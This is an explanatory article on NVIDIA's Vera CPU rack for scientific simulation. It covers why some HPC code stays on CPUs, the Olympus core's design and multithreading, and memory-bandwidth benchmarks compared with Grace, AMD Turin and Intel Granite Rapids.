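# NVIDIA's Vera CPU rack for scientific computing

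## What NVIDIA announced and why some science still runs on CPUs

The NVIDIA Vera CPU rack is a liquid-cooled cabinet of 192 server processors for scientific simulation. NVIDIA announced it on 16 November 2026, around the time of SC26, the year's main supercomputing conference. The rack is designed for high-performance computing (HPC), which means running one large calculation across many processors at once. HPC is used to forecast the weather and to simulate proteins and the air flowing around a car.

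The rack is unusual for an NVIDIA product because it runs simulations on CPUs. A CPU (central processing unit) is the general-purpose chip that runs the programs in any computer. A GPU (graphics processing unit), the kind of chip NVIDIA built its business on, has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers at the same time. NVIDIA has spent nearly two decades persuading scientists to move their programs onto GPUs, and many have done so. The new rack is for programs that have not been moved. NVIDIA says it is meant for climate modeling, molecular dynamics (simulating how atoms move) and "other unaccelerated, next-generation scientific workloads". "Unaccelerated" programs run only on CPUs. NVIDIA also intends the rack for a newer kind of user, AI agents that launch simulations as part of a research task.

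Dell Technologies, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro will sell the rack. NVIDIA expects the first ones in early 2027 and has not given prices, according to Guerrero (2026) in *NVIDIA lanza sistema de 192 procesadores Vera para simulaciones científicas*. *NVIDIA's Vera CPU Takes Aim at x86 in Scientific Computing* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) gives the same date, citing NVIDIA's newsroom, but wrongly describes early 2027 as "a little over a year" away when it was months away. The date is second-hand, but both outlets attribute it to NVIDIA and it seems plausible.

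The processor inside the rack is already on the market. NVIDIA promised that system builders and cloud partners would offer Vera systems in the fall of 2026, and by late October customers could rent standalone Vera processors in Oracle's cloud (Roach, 2026, *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment*).

### From a core to a rack

A core is the part of a processor that carries out a program's instructions. Early processors had one core, while Vera has 88 on a single piece of silicon. NVIDIA calls the core design Olympus. A socket, as people in the field use the word, is one whole processor, packaged to plug into a circuit board. A node is a computer with one or more sockets, their memory, and a network connection, and it runs its own copy of the operating system. A rack is a cabinet that holds many nodes and supplies them with power and cooling.

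The most detailed outside test of Vera so far is *NVIDIA Vera*, a University of Bristol study (Moore, Green and McIntosh-Smith, 2026). It covers one socket on an early engineering board. The results are informative about the chip, but they don't show how well the rack's 192 chips work together, which also depends on the network.

A weather model shows why the network matters. The program divides the atmosphere into a grid of boxes, stacked in columns over the map, and stores the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity for each box. It moves the grid forward in time a few seconds per step. The new values in a box depend mostly on the old values in that box and the boxes next to it, so the program can cut the map into patches and give each core one patch. Before every step, a core needs the latest values for the boxes just across its patch's borders, which other cores hold. Cores in the same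 socket can read these values from shared memory, but nodes have to send them to each other as messages over the network.

Suppose the map is a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 columns. With 100 cores, each core gets a patch of 100 by 100, so it computes 10,000 columns per step and fetches about 400 from its neighbors. With 10,000 cores, each patch shrinks to 10 by 10, so each core computes 100 columns and fetches about 40. The arithmetic per core falls by a factor of 100 but the fetching only by a factor of 10, so fetching takes up a larger share of each step. At some point, adding cores stops helping. A full rack of Vera processors has 16,896 cores, more than enough to make fetching a problem in this example, though real programs often reduce the problem by letting several cores share a larger patch.

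A single forecast can use so many cores mainly because finer grids require much more computation. Halving the spacing between columns in both directions gives four times as many columns. The time step usually has to be halved as well to keep the calculation stable, so doubling the resolution takes eight times the work.

Simulations of molecules divide the work in a similar way, but the atoms move. The program cuts the simulated volume into boxes and assigns the atoms in each box to a core. For each atom, the core adds up the forces from other atoms within a cutoff distance, which again requires copies of atoms from just across the border. When an atom drifts into the next box, another core takes over its calculations. Electrical forces are harder to handle because they reach across the entire volume. Programs commonly compute them with a Fourier transform, a mathematical step in which each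 processor must exchange data with many others, including distant ones.

Some communication also involves every core at once. A fluid-flow program often finds the pressure by repeatedly guessing it and measuring the error over the whole grid. Each measurement is a sum over all the cores, and none of them can continue until the total comes back, so one slow message holds up the entire machine.

### Limited by memory or by arithmetic

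Even a core with no messages to wait for may spend most of its time idle. In many scientific programs, fetching two numbers from main memory takes longer than adding them. Such a program is memory-bound, meaning its speed depends on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the processor can move to and from main memory. If the arithmetic takes longer, the program is compute-bound.

For example, a program might multiply each number in a long list by a constant, add the matching number from a second list, and store the result in a third. Each result takes two floating-point operations, or FLOPs (here, a multiplication and an addition on decimal numbers). It also moves 24 bytes to or from memory, because the processor reads two 8-byte numbers and writes one. NVIDIA says Vera's memory delivers up to 1.2 terabytes (trillion bytes) per second. At 24 bytes per result, that allows at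 most about 50 billion results, or 100 billion FLOPs, per second. The arithmetic units on a chip of this size can do trillions of FLOPs per second, so nearly all of them sit idle, and doubling their number would save no time.

This toy calculation is a standard test, the "triad" in the STREAM benchmark. Moore and colleagues chose it as their main measure of memory bandwidth because many HPC programs do a little arithmetic on a lot of data loaded from memory.

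By contrast, multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers) of 1,000 by 1,000 takes about 2 billion FLOPs, but the two inputs and the result occupy only 24 million bytes. That is roughly 83 FLOPs per byte, a thousand times the ratio in the triad. If the processor keeps the numbers in its caches, the small fast memories next to the cores, main memory hardly limits the speed and more arithmetic units do help.

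Grid programs for weather, climate and fluid flow mostly resemble the triad, sweeping over large arrays and doing a modest amount of work on each value. Molecular dynamics depends more on arithmetic, because a core computes forces between many pairs of atoms whose data is already in its cache. NVIDIA's two headline uses, climate and molecules, therefore put rather different demands on the chip. Moore and colleagues found Vera fastest on most of the programs they ran and attributed much of this to its memory system. On a few compute-bound programs, it was slower than Intel's and AMD's processors. They connect this with NVIDIA's wider product line, in which GPUs handle heavy arithmetic.

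### Why the programs have not moved to GPUs

Memory-bound programs still run on CPUs mostly because of software obstacles, not because CPUs are good at them. A current data center GPU has several times the memory bandwidth of Vera, so a weather model that ran entirely on GPUs ought to benefit a great deal.

The first reason some science still runs on CPUs is that its code is large and old. A big weather or climate model has hundreds of thousands of lines, largely in Fortran, a programming language from the 1950s that scientists still use heavily, and several generations of researchers have added to it. The running time is spread across routines for air motion, radiation, clouds, turbulence, soil and other processes, often written by different people with different habits, so a programmer can't speed up the whole model by rewriting one loop.

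Because of that spread, moving only part of a program to a GPU gives a disappointing speedup. Suppose a team moves routines that account for half the running time, and the GPU runs them ten times as fast. The unmoved half still takes 50% of the original time and the moved half now takes 5%, so the whole program runs only about 1.8 times as fast. If the team moves 90% of the work, the program still runs only about 5.3 times as fast. Most of the speedup comes near the end of the project, after the team has spent most of the money.

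A program that runs only partly on the GPU can also lose time copying data. CPUs and GPUs traditionally have separate memories, so data must cross a comparatively slow link each time the calculation passes from one to the other. A few crossings per time step can cancel the whole speedup. Faster links are reducing this problem. When Vera is paired with NVIDIA's own GPUs, the link between them carries 1.8 terabytes per second, which NVIDIA (2026) says is seven times the speed of PCIe Gen 6, the usual connection. But a computing center gets this benefit only if it buys that hardware, and someone still has to write the GPU code.

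Branching logic causes a different problem. An NVIDIA GPU runs its threads (parallel strands of a program) in groups of 32, and the threads in a group normally execute the same instruction together. If each thread handles one column of air and only one column in the group contains an ice cloud, the other 31 threads sit idle while that column's thread runs the ice-cloud instructions. Each CPU core follows its own path through the program, so it can skip those instructions for a clear column. Weather models contain many such conditions, including whether it is raining, whether the ground is frozen and whether the sun has set. Programmers can reorganize the work to reduce the idle time, but that means rethinking the routine, which takes much more effort than translating it.

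Some problems are also too small to use many GPUs efficiently. A GPU needs a great many independent calculations to keep its arithmetic units busy. A climate study that simulates centuries on a coarse grid has relatively few columns but many time steps, which must run in order. Splitting the grid across many GPUs leaves each one with too few columns to keep it busy.

Finally, somebody has to check and maintain the GPU version. It adds numbers in a different order from the CPU version, which changes the last digits of the results. In a chaotic system like the weather, those differences grow until the two forecasts no longer match, even if both versions are correct. The team therefore needs statistical tests to show that the new program gives the same climate, or equally good forecasts. After that, it may have to update both versions whenever a scientist improves the cloud scheme. Research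 grants fund new science far more readily than this testing and maintenance.

MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, worked with partners to move COSMO, a regional weather model shared by several European weather services, to GPUs. They rewrote the part that computes air motion, replacing the Fortran with C++ and a library that could produce both CPU and GPU code from one source. For most of the remaining routines, they kept the Fortran and added directives, which are annotations that make the compiler generate GPU code. In 2016, MeteoSwiss became the first national weather service to run its regular forecasts on GPUs. The move took weather scientists and computer scientists years of joint work, for an organization that had one model to run and a deadline every day.

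The standard public version of the Weather Research and Forecasting model (WRF), by contrast, still runs on CPUs. It is free, and universities and forecasters worldwide use it. Researchers have moved individual pieces of WRF to GPUs, and a company called TempoQuest sells a GPU version, so the physics doesn't prevent the move. Most users have stayed with the public version, often with their own modifications, which a GPU version wouldn't automatically include. Guerrero notes that NVIDIA advertises Vera for WRF, among other programs.

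Moving such a program to Vera is a much smaller job. Most scientific clusters use x86 processors from Intel and AMD, while Vera uses the Arm instruction set, so a program compiled for one will not run directly on the other. Ordinary Fortran or C++ needs to be recompiled, which may take an afternoon, or a few weeks if an old library is hard to compile. Programmers must replace any code written by hand in x86 instructions.

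NVIDIA is trying to make that step easier. Alongside the rack, it released a software kit, HPC SDK 26.11, with compilers and libraries for Vera and a public test version of a new Fortran compiler. Guerrero reports that NVIDIA worked with supercomputing centers on it so that scientists would not have to rewrite their programs. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia claims Vera CPU can gain up to 39% performance boost*, reports NVIDIA's claim that older code runs faster on Vera without changes and that tuning for the Olympus core can add up to 39%. Even that best case suggests that most of Vera's performance is available without tuning, which is the main attraction for a group with no programmers to spare.

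For programs that have already moved to GPUs, NVIDIA sells other equipment, including its Vera Rubin NVL4 systems, which put GPUs into racks for research institutes. Many computing centers need both CPUs and GPUs, because they serve hundreds of research groups and can't tell all of them to rewrite their code. The Texas Advanced Computing Center, which tested Vera before installing it in its coming Horizon machine, talks about bringing the chip to "our CPU users", which suggests it sees them as an established group.

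### From Grace to Vera

Vera is NVIDIA's second data center CPU. The first, Grace, has 72 Neoverse V2 cores, a design NVIDIA licensed from Arm, the British company that develops the Arm instruction set. Grace is best known for being paired with GPUs. According to Moore and colleagues, four of the ten fastest supercomputers in June 2026 supported the Arm instruction set, and two of those combined NVIDIA's Grace CPU with its Hopper GPU.

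But Grace was also used on its own. In July 2026 NVIDIA said it had shipped hundreds of thousands of standalone Grace servers (Roach, 2026, *Nvidia has shipped 'hundreds of thousands of Grace standalone servers'*). Isambard 3, a supercomputer in Bristol, has 384 nodes with two Grace processors in each. It was already using standalone Grace CPUs for scientific computing, which 24/7 Wall St. overlooks when it calls the November rack the first standalone CPU attack on x86 in that field.

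NVIDIA designed Vera's core itself and launched the chip as a separate product on 16 March 2026. It called Vera the first processor "purpose-built for the age of agentic AI and reinforcement learning", a pitch that had little to do with weather. AI agents are systems in which a model plans a task and carries it out by running programs, and those programs need CPUs. Reinforcement learning trains a model through trial and error, which can also mean running a lot of code. NVIDIA announced a rack of 256 Vera processors that could sustain more than 22,500 separate computing environments at once. Each processor has 88 cores, for a total of 22,528, so each environment gets its own core.

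Thousands of agents can each test their own piece of code without exchanging data, and a slow one doesn't hold up the others. When a simulation such as a weather forecast is divided over the same cores, they have to exchange the values at the borders of their regions at every step and often add up a total across the entire machine. This requires a network with short delays, which the agents can mostly do without.

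Manufacturers were pitching Vera to scientists well before November. Supermicro offered its version of the 256-processor rack, with Ethernet networking, for "traditional as yet unaccelerated HPC workloads" as well as for agents. In March, HPE (2026) had introduced a Vera blade, a slim removable computer module, for its Cray supercomputers, with up to 640 processors per rack. Los Alamos National Laboratory plans to put 2,300 standalone Vera processors into Mission, a supercomputer from that Cray family. NVIDIA says the design also includes Quantum-X800 InfiniBand, the low-delay network that the November rack uses.

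The announcement of 16 November introduced a standard package: a rack with InfiniBand already in it, available from four manufacturers, with compilers aimed at old scientific code. Scientists already had a chance to use Vera, and there was already a plan to pair it with InfiniBand. The new rack has 192 processors, compared with 256 in the March design. A laboratory that can commission a Cray supercomputer could already get most of this, so the package is more useful to a university or a smaller weather service that wants to buy a rack or two and run its existing programs.

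## The processor core and its two threads

A processor works in clock cycles, typically a few billion per second. Designers can make a core faster by shortening the cycle or by getting more done in each one, and NVIDIA relied mainly on the second for Olympus. NVIDIA argues in its white paper, reprinted in GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture*, that higher clock speeds use more power and are harder to sustain when all the cores are active. This applies to simulations, which keep all the cores active for hours. NVIDIA claims that Olympus completes up to 50% more instructions per cycle than the cores in Grace.

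### An instruction's path through the core

The triad, the multiply-and-add test described earlier, is a convenient example because its loop is short. A compiler for Arm might turn the loop into seven instructions. Two load numbers from the two lists, one multiplies and adds, and one stores the result. The other three move to the next position, check whether the list has ended, and jump back to the top of the loop. Each load, calculation and store handles two numbers, so one pass through the loop produces two results.

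The core first fetches instructions from a small cache reserved for them. Olympus can fetch 16 per cycle, but it needs the location of the next ones. At the end of the loop, that location depends on whether the list has ended, and the core executes that check only several cycles later. A circuit called the branch predictor therefore guesses the outcome of the branch (an instruction that may jump to another part of the program). In a long loop the guess is nearly always right. A cloud routine that does one thing in rain and another in dry air is harder to predict, and after a wrong guess the core has to discard the work it started on the wrong path.

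Olympus can predict two taken branches (branches that jump) per cycle. With only one, the triad loop would supply seven instructions per cycle, too few to fill the next stage, which handles ten. With two, it supplies 14. Compilers often reduce this problem by repeating the loop body several times so that the program jumps less often. According to NVIDIA's white paper, Olympus processes up to 3.5 times as many taken branches per cycle as the competition, but NVIDIA measured this on programs typical of AI agents, such as Python and compilers. Simulations with long, regular loops probably gain less.

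The instructions then enter a 48-entry queue, and the core decodes up to ten per cycle, translating them into the internal operations that its hardware carries out. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU in Detail* gives only eight for AMD's current server core, Zen 5, and six for both Intel's Redwood Cove and the Neoverse V2 core in Grace. The AMD and Intel cores also cache recently decoded instructions, so a short loop can skip their decoders. Even with this cache, Moore and colleagues put the sustained rate at eight operations per cycle for Zen 5 and six for Redwood Cove. NVIDIA left such a cache out of Olympus because it works less well when a program has too much code to fit. That is a problem for interpreters and compilers, but the inner loops of a simulation usually fit.

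After decoding, the core assigns each result its own storage slot, a step called renaming. The triad loop uses the same few register names on every pass, so without renaming the second pass would have to wait for the first to finish with them. With renaming, the core can start several passes at once. Each operation runs once its inputs are ready, even if an earlier one is still waiting for memory. The reorder buffer tracks the original order so that results take effect in the order the program specifies. A bigger buffer lets the core look further ahead for operations that are ready to run, but NVIDIA has not disclosed the size of Vera's, according to ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA’s Vera CPU*.

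Finally, the operations run in 18 pipelines, each of which can accept a new operation every cycle. Eight handle whole-number arithmetic and branches, six handle vectors, and four move data between the core and its nearest cache. Each pass of the triad needs two loads for a single multiply-add. The core can do at most four loads per cycle, so it can complete at most two passes per cycle. This leaves at least four of the six vector pipelines idle, even if all the data is in the nearest cache. Matrix multiplication needs far fewer loads per calculation and can keep all six busy.

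### Peak arithmetic

Each Olympus core has six vector units, which apply one instruction to several numbers at once. Each unit is 128 bits wide, enough for two 64-bit double-precision numbers, the usual format for careful scientific work. According to NVIDIA's *Olympus CPU Core Software Optimization Guide* (2025), all six can start a multiply-add in the same cycle. A multiply-add counts as two FLOPs, so the core's peak is 6 units × 2 numbers × 2 operations = 24 FLOPs per cycle. Grace has four such units per core, for a peak of 16.

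AMD and Intel use fewer but wider units. Zen 5 and Redwood Cove each have two 512-bit units that can multiply and add, and a 512-bit vector holds eight double-precision numbers. That gives 2 × 8 × 2 = 32 FLOPs per cycle, a third more than Olympus. The last column below shows the peak multiplied by the number of cores in the processors that Moore and colleagues tested.

| Core | Processor | Decoder width | Multiply-add units | FLOPs per cycle, one core | FLOPs per cycle, all cores |
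|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympus | NVIDIA Vera, 88 cores | 10 | 6 × 128 bits | 24 | 2,112 |
| Neoverse V2 | NVIDIA Grace, 72 cores | 6 | 4 × 128 bits | 16 | 1,152 |
| Zen 5 | AMD Turin, 96 cores | 8 | 2 × 512 bits | 32 | 3,072 |
| Redwood Cove | Intel Granite Rapids, 96 cores | 6 | 2 × 512 bits | 32 | 3,072 |

Converting this to FLOPs per second requires the clock speed, which neither NVIDIA's datasheet nor the study by Moore and colleagues gives. Vera's peak is about 2.1 trillion FLOPs per second for every gigahertz. If all 88 cores ran at 3 GHz, for example, the peak would be 6.3 trillion. At the same clock speed, either of the 96-core chips would have a 45% higher peak. Single precision, which many weather and molecular programs use for part of their work, doubles every figure in the table, so the ratios stay the same.

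Vera therefore falls behind on compute-bound programs when the compiler can pack their arithmetic into wide vectors. Moore and colleagues say its narrower vectors caused its losses on miniBUDE, which fits drug molecules to proteins, and contributed to those on the molecular dynamics program GROMACS. Narrower vectors also require more instructions for the same work. On miniBUDE, each Vera core issued 3.91 times as many instructions as a Turin core, close to the fourfold difference between 128-bit and 512-bit vectors. This is one reason Olympus needs such a wide front end. At peak, six of the ten instructions it can decode per cycle are vector arithmetic, while an x86 core needs only two.

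The advantage reverses when the compiler can't pack the numbers together, as often happens in old code with complicated conditions inside its loops. Each instruction then handles a single number, however wide the unit is. Olympus can still start six multiply-adds per cycle, or 12 FLOPs, while the two wide units in an x86 core can start only two, or 4 FLOPs. The peak figures in the table are therefore a poor guide to how the chips compare on untuned code.

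Hardly any program reaches the peak rate, partly because each calculation takes several cycles. NVIDIA's guide lists four cycles for a multiply-add, but the next one can start after two if it only adds to the same running total. A program that adds a long list into one total therefore gets one multiply-add every two cycles, a twelfth of the peak rate. It would need at least 12 separate totals to keep all six units busy. The compiler could split the sum, but GCC, the free compiler that Moore and colleagues used, doesn't do this by default because changing the order of the additions changes the rounding.

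### The test setup

The outside measurements below all come from one early engineering board, which NVIDIA lent to Moore and colleagues. The board was air-cooled and had a power cap equivalent to 450 watts, the top of the 250-to-450-watt range NVIDIA offers. A processor with a lower cap might have to run at a lower clock speed, so a Vera system configured to save power may perform worse than this board did.

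The researchers compared Vera with three processors. For Grace, they used one socket of a node in Isambard 3, the Bristol supercomputer. The other two were an AMD EPYC 9R45, from the Turin family, and an Intel Xeon 6975P-C, from the Granite Rapids family. They rented both from Amazon's cloud, which uses its own versions of these chips, and had each machine to themselves. They chose these two because they were available and because each has 96 cores, close to Vera's 88. AMD and Intel also sell processors with more cores. In its own comparison, NVIDIA used a 128-core Turin, which by the arithmetic above has nearly twice Vera's peak FLOPs per cycle.

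Moore and colleagues compiled everything with the same version of GCC and used the same open-source mathematical libraries on all four chips. This keeps differences between vendors' software out of the comparison, but a computing center would use the libraries that Intel, AMD and NVIDIA tune for their own processors. Even with one compiler, the comparison isn't quite equal, because on miniBUDE GCC generated 256-bit instructions for the Intel chip, leaving half the width of its vector units unused.

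The researchers ran most of the programs only once in each configuration, so differences of a few percent don't mean much. To their knowledge, theirs is the first independent study of Vera's internal design for HPC. NVIDIA lent them the board before release and hosted them at its headquarters to explain the core, but they published their scripts and reported several tests in which another processor did better. I don't expect the larger differences to disappear on production hardware, though the smaller ones might.

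### Two threads on one core

A core that reorders instructions can still sit idle when a program keeps waiting for memory or for its own earlier results. Many processors therefore let the operating system place two threads on each core, so that one can use time the other would waste. This is called simultaneous multithreading. Intel's version is Hyper-Threading, and NVIDIA's is Spatial Multithreading.

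With Hyper-Threading, each thread has its own registers and half of certain buffers, including the reorder buffer. The two threads share the execution units, and an operation from either thread can go to any suitable free unit. If one thread is waiting for memory, the other can use all the units. If both have a lot of arithmetic to do, they compete for the units, and how much one thread slows down depends on what the other is doing.

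Olympus also divides the units. A thread running alone can use the whole core. When a second thread becomes active, the hardware detects it and splits nearly everything in half. Each thread can then send 5 operations per cycle to the execution units instead of 10. Each also gets half the vector throughput, equivalent to three units, for a peak of 12 FLOPs per cycle. The branch predictor, which can make two predictions per cycle, makes one for each thread. When one thread goes idle, the other gets the whole core back. ServeTheHome notes that the execution pipelines come in pairs, which makes this split practical.

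The threads still share the core's caches, and a few specialized instructions, including some for cryptography, keep full speed because each thread has its own pipeline for them. A setting in the BIOS, the software that starts the machine, can also delay dividing the vector units until both threads are running vector instructions. This helps when one thread is doing arithmetic and the other only handles files or network traffic.

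NVIDIA explains the design using the example of AI agents. A cloud provider may run two unrelated agents on the same core, and it doesn't want one agent's heavy calculation to slow the other unpredictably. Simulations have less of this problem, because both threads usually run the same program on similar patches of the grid. Steady speed still helps them, since every core waits for the slowest one at the end of a step. The drawback is that a busy thread can't use units the other thread leaves idle, so in principle Hyper-Threading should do better when two threads alternate between bursts of arithmetic and waiting.

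### Where the second thread helps and where it hurts

Moore and colleagues found the clearest gain on Neutral, a small program that follows neutrons as they scatter through a material. Each neutron takes its own random path, so the program jumps around in memory and spends much of its time waiting for data. With one thread per core, it completed only 1.17 instructions per cycle on a core that can decode ten, so a thread loses little when it has to give up half of the core. With two threads, the core completed 2.31 instructions per cycle, and the program ran 1.91 times as fast. The second thread added little pressure on memory, and the rate of cache misses (requests for data that a cache doesn't hold) stayed about the same.

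A second thread can also help a program that rarely accesses memory. The researchers ran nine of the NAS Parallel Benchmarks, small test programs that NASA derived from fluid-flow calculations. One of them, EP, generates random numbers independently on every core. Its instructions form long chains in which each depends on the previous result, like the running total described above, so a single thread leaves many units idle. A second thread supplies another independent chain that can use them. EP ran 1.39 times as fast with two threads as with one, and the core completed 1.43 times as many instructions per cycle at a similar clock speed.

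Four of the nine NAS programs gained from the second thread. FT, which performs a large Fourier transform like those in many molecular programs, slowed the most, running at 0.61 times its single-thread speed with two threads per core. The cache had room for only one thread's data, so the two threads repeatedly pushed out each other's data. Misses in the core's private 2-megabyte cache rose by a factor of 3.4, and the miss rate in the larger cache shared by all the cores rose from 20.4% to 32.8%.

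The loss on FT was avoidable. The program processes its data in blocks, and when the researchers cut the block size from 32 to 8, using two threads per core made it 1.13 times as fast. On a smaller version of the problem, the second thread had made almost no difference even with the original block size. A user whose program slows down with 176 threads may therefore only need to change the block size, if the program allows it.

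Full scientific programs gained less. The speeds that Moore and colleagues report imply that the second thread made the weather model WRF about 8% faster. The gain was about 9% for the force calculation in CP2K, which simulates atoms, and 14% for CASTEP, which calculates the properties of materials. They report an average gain of 11% for scientific programs on Vera and 5% for Intel's Hyper-Threading. The Intel average covers only the programs that Hyper-Threading helped, so Vera's lead is probably larger than the gap between the two averages. They couldn't make the same comparison with AMD because Amazon's Turin machine didn't offer a second thread.

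These results don't prove that splitting a core is better than sharing it, because Olympus is also a much wider core than Redwood Cove. Half of Olympus can handle five operations per cycle, nearly as many as the whole Intel core. Isolating the effect of splitting would require testing two versions of Olympus, one that splits the core and one that shares it. The core adapts when the second thread is idle, so the same machine can run one program with 88 threads and the next with 176. A short trial of each thread count shows which is faster for a given program.

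### Eighty-eight cores on one die

The speed of a program that divides its work among the cores of a socket also depends on how quickly those cores can pass data to each other. When one core writes a value that another needs, the hardware has to find the newest copy in one core's cache and deliver it to the other core. The time this takes is called the core-to-core latency. It depends heavily on whether the two cores are on the same die, a single piece of silicon.

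Large dies are expensive and more likely to contain defects, so AMD and Intel spread their server cores over several smaller dies, called chiplets. AMD's 96-core Turin has 12 chiplets with eight cores each, and Intel's Granite Rapids has three larger ones. NVIDIA kept all 88 Vera cores on one die. ServeTheHome reports that Vera has six dies on a common base, and that the other five hold the memory and input/output circuits. The cores and their shared cache are connected by a mesh, a grid of links that NVIDIA says can carry 3.4 terabytes per second.

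Moore and colleagues measured the delays by having one core write to a small block of shared memory while another tried to read it, repeating this for every pair of cores. On Vera, the slowest pair took 77 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Cores in the same Turin chiplet took only about 27, the best result on any of the chips. But each Turin core shares its chiplet with just seven of the other 95, and reaching the rest took between 130 and 244 nanoseconds. On Intel's Granite Rapids, two cores on the same chiplet took 45 to 61 nanoseconds, and each hop to another chiplet added about 14. Vera's average delay was 31% lower than Granite Rapids' and 17% lower than Grace's, although Grace has fewer cores to connect.

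NVIDIA claims in its white paper that Vera has up to 50% lower latency than x86 chips. The measurements support that for pairs of cores on different Turin chiplets. Granite Rapids' latency is closer to Vera's than the claim suggests, at least on average.

If the cores run at 3 GHz, a core that waits 77 nanoseconds loses about 230 cycles, enough for some 5,500 FLOPs at peak. Programs can often hide the wait by doing other work, but not when every core needs the same total before it can continue. If the cores add up the total in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on, 88 cores need seven rounds. Even if every round took as long as an exchange between Vera's slowest pair of cores, the sum would take about 540 nanoseconds. Turin's 96 cores also need seven rounds, which take roughly 600 to 1,060 nanoseconds if the program keeps the first three inside the chiplets, and longer otherwise.

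The difference is too small to matter for a program that computes for several milliseconds between totals. It matters more for solvers that need a new total every few microseconds, as happens when a modest grid is divided among many cores. Vera's other advantage is that users can mostly ignore which core gets which patch, while on Turin it helps to keep neighboring patches on the same chiplet.

In tests with increasing numbers of cores, Vera was the fastest of the four chips at every core count on seven of the nine NAS programs. Moore and colleagues attribute this good scaling partly to Vera's low latencies. The evidence is weaker when only some cores are in use, because they added cores in numerical order, which fills one Turin chiplet before starting on the next. Their memory tests showed that this order slows Turin's scaling considerably but makes no difference on Vera. The order doesn't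 matter when all cores are in use, but Vera's much higher memory bandwidth then also contributes, and the scaling tests can't separate its effect from that of low latency.

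## Memory bandwidth, latency and their effect on a simulation

For many simulations, Vera's main advantage is how quickly data reaches its cores. xpu.pub (2026) argues that the chip's memory and internal links set it apart, rather than the design of the core. The benefit depends on how a simulation uses memory. A loop that reads long lists in order can use nearly all of Vera's bandwidth, while a program that reads from scattered locations in a very large data set may run faster on an older AMD chip.

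### Peak and sustained bandwidth

A processor exchanges data with main memory over channels, separate sets of wires that work in parallel. Vera has 32 channels. Each is 32 bits (4 bytes) wide and makes 9,600 million transfers per second, so the peak bandwidth is:

9,600 million transfers per second × 4 bytes × 32 channels = 1,228.8 GB/s

Grace also has 32 channels, but they are half as wide and a little slower, for a peak of 546 GB/s.

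Programs never quite reach peak memory bandwidth, partly because memory chips pause to refresh their contents and to switch between reading and writing. Moore and colleagues measured sustained bandwidth with the STREAM triad. On Vera, they used three lists of 183 million numbers, almost 1.5 GB each, so that the caches could hold only a small part of the data. Vera sustained 1,088.2 GB/s, or 88.6% of its peak. Intel's Granite Rapids reached 552.6 GB/s, Grace 449.4 and AMD's Turin 332.1. NVIDIA cites another outside test, by the review site Phoronix, in which Vera sustained 90% of its peak on the triad. Roach also reports that Vera has a "massive" bandwidth lead over a server with two Intel Xeon 6 processors.

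With only 12 of its 88 cores active, Vera moved 725.5 GB/s, two-thirds of its maximum bandwidth. A purely memory-bound program would therefore run only 1.5 times as fast on all 88 cores as on 12. The other 76 cores mainly help with the arithmetic that real programs also do.

Vera users also have to think less about where their data is. The Granite Rapids machine divided its memory into three regions, one for each chiplet, and a core gets data fastest from its own region. The operating system usually places data in the region of the core that first writes to it. If a program sets up all its data on one core, as some older ones do, most of the data can end up in one region, leaving the other two regions' memory channels idle. Vera treats all of a socket's memory as one region, so this can't happen within a socket.

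### How other processors could narrow the gap

Turin's STREAM result looks low. According to ServeTheHome's *Normalizing NVIDIA Vera Benchmarks to AMD EPYC Turin A Framework*, the 128-core Turin has 12 channels of DDR5-6400, the standard server memory of its generation, with a peak of about 600 GB/s. The Turin chip in Amazon's cloud sustained little more than half of that. Moore and colleagues couldn't work out its peak, which depends on the memory modules Amazon installed. Some processors read a block of memory before overwriting it, and STREAM doesn't count that read. This can lower the reported bandwidth, although ordinary programs often do the extra read too.

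Turin performed better in NVIDIA's own tests than in the Bristol tests. The white paper reprinted by GamesBeat gives the 128-core model 3.1 GB/s per core, or about 400 GB/s in total. Vera's sustained bandwidth is 2.7 times that total, compared with 3.3 times Turin's bandwidth in the Bristol tests.

NVIDIA prefers to compare bandwidth per core, where it claims a lead over AMD of more than four to one (12.7 GB/s against 3.1). ServeTheHome objects that this comparison divides AMD's bandwidth by 128 cores and NVIDIA's by only 88. A 96-core Turin with the same total bandwidth as the 128-core chip would get about 4.1 GB/s per core, reducing Vera's lead to about three to one.

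Some current Intel chips can come closer to Vera's memory bandwidth than the one in the Bristol tests. Moore and colleagues note that other Granite Rapids models have more memory channels. Some also accept MRDIMMs, modules that read from two groups of memory chips at once and send the data at twice the speed of either group. Twelve channels of MRDIMMs at 8,800 million transfers per second have a peak bandwidth of about 845 GB/s, roughly 70% of Vera's.

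AMD's next generation, Venice, should overtake Vera in memory bandwidth. AMD's *Agentic AI* (2026) lists 16 channels and MRDIMMs at up to 12,800 million transfers per second. Each channel carries 8 bytes at a time, so the peak is 1,638 GB/s, a third more than Vera's. With ordinary DDR5-8000 modules, it would be 1,024 GB/s, slightly less than Vera's. TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip* reports that AMD was aiming to launch the 256-core model in the last quarter of 2026 and the full range in 2027. As ServeTheHome points out, comparing the bandwidth of processors from different years is largely a comparison of memory generations. Vera has more bandwidth than Turin, but its lead over AMD may not last long after the rack ships in November.

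### What more bandwidth does for a program

The roofline model gives a quick estimate of how much a program gains from faster memory. It compares the two limits introduced earlier, arithmetic and data movement, and takes the lower one:

attainable speed = the smaller of peak arithmetic and (bandwidth × FLOPs per byte)

The triad does 2 FLOPs for every 24 bytes it moves, so at 1,088.2 GB/s Vera can run it at about 91 billion FLOPs per second. That is 1.4% of Vera's peak with all cores at 3 GHz.

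Doubling the bandwidth would raise the triad to about 181 billion FLOPs per second, while doubling the arithmetic units would not speed it up. The large matrix multiplication performs about 83 FLOPs per byte, so it would run faster with twice the arithmetic units but not with twice the bandwidth.

The next table applies the formula to all four processors, using the bandwidths that Moore and colleagues measured and assuming a 3 GHz clock for each. The last column gives the FLOPs per byte above which arithmetic, rather than memory bandwidth, limits performance.

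| Processor | Sustained bandwidth, GB/s | Triad limit, billion FLOPs per second | Peak arithmetic at 3 GHz, billion FLOPs per second | FLOPs per byte where the limits meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 1,088.2 | 91 | 6,336 | 5.8 |
| Granite Rapids | 552.6 | 46 | 9,216 | 16.7 |
| Grace | 449.4 | 37 | 3,456 | 7.7 |
| Turin | 332.1 | 28 | 9,216 | 27.8 |

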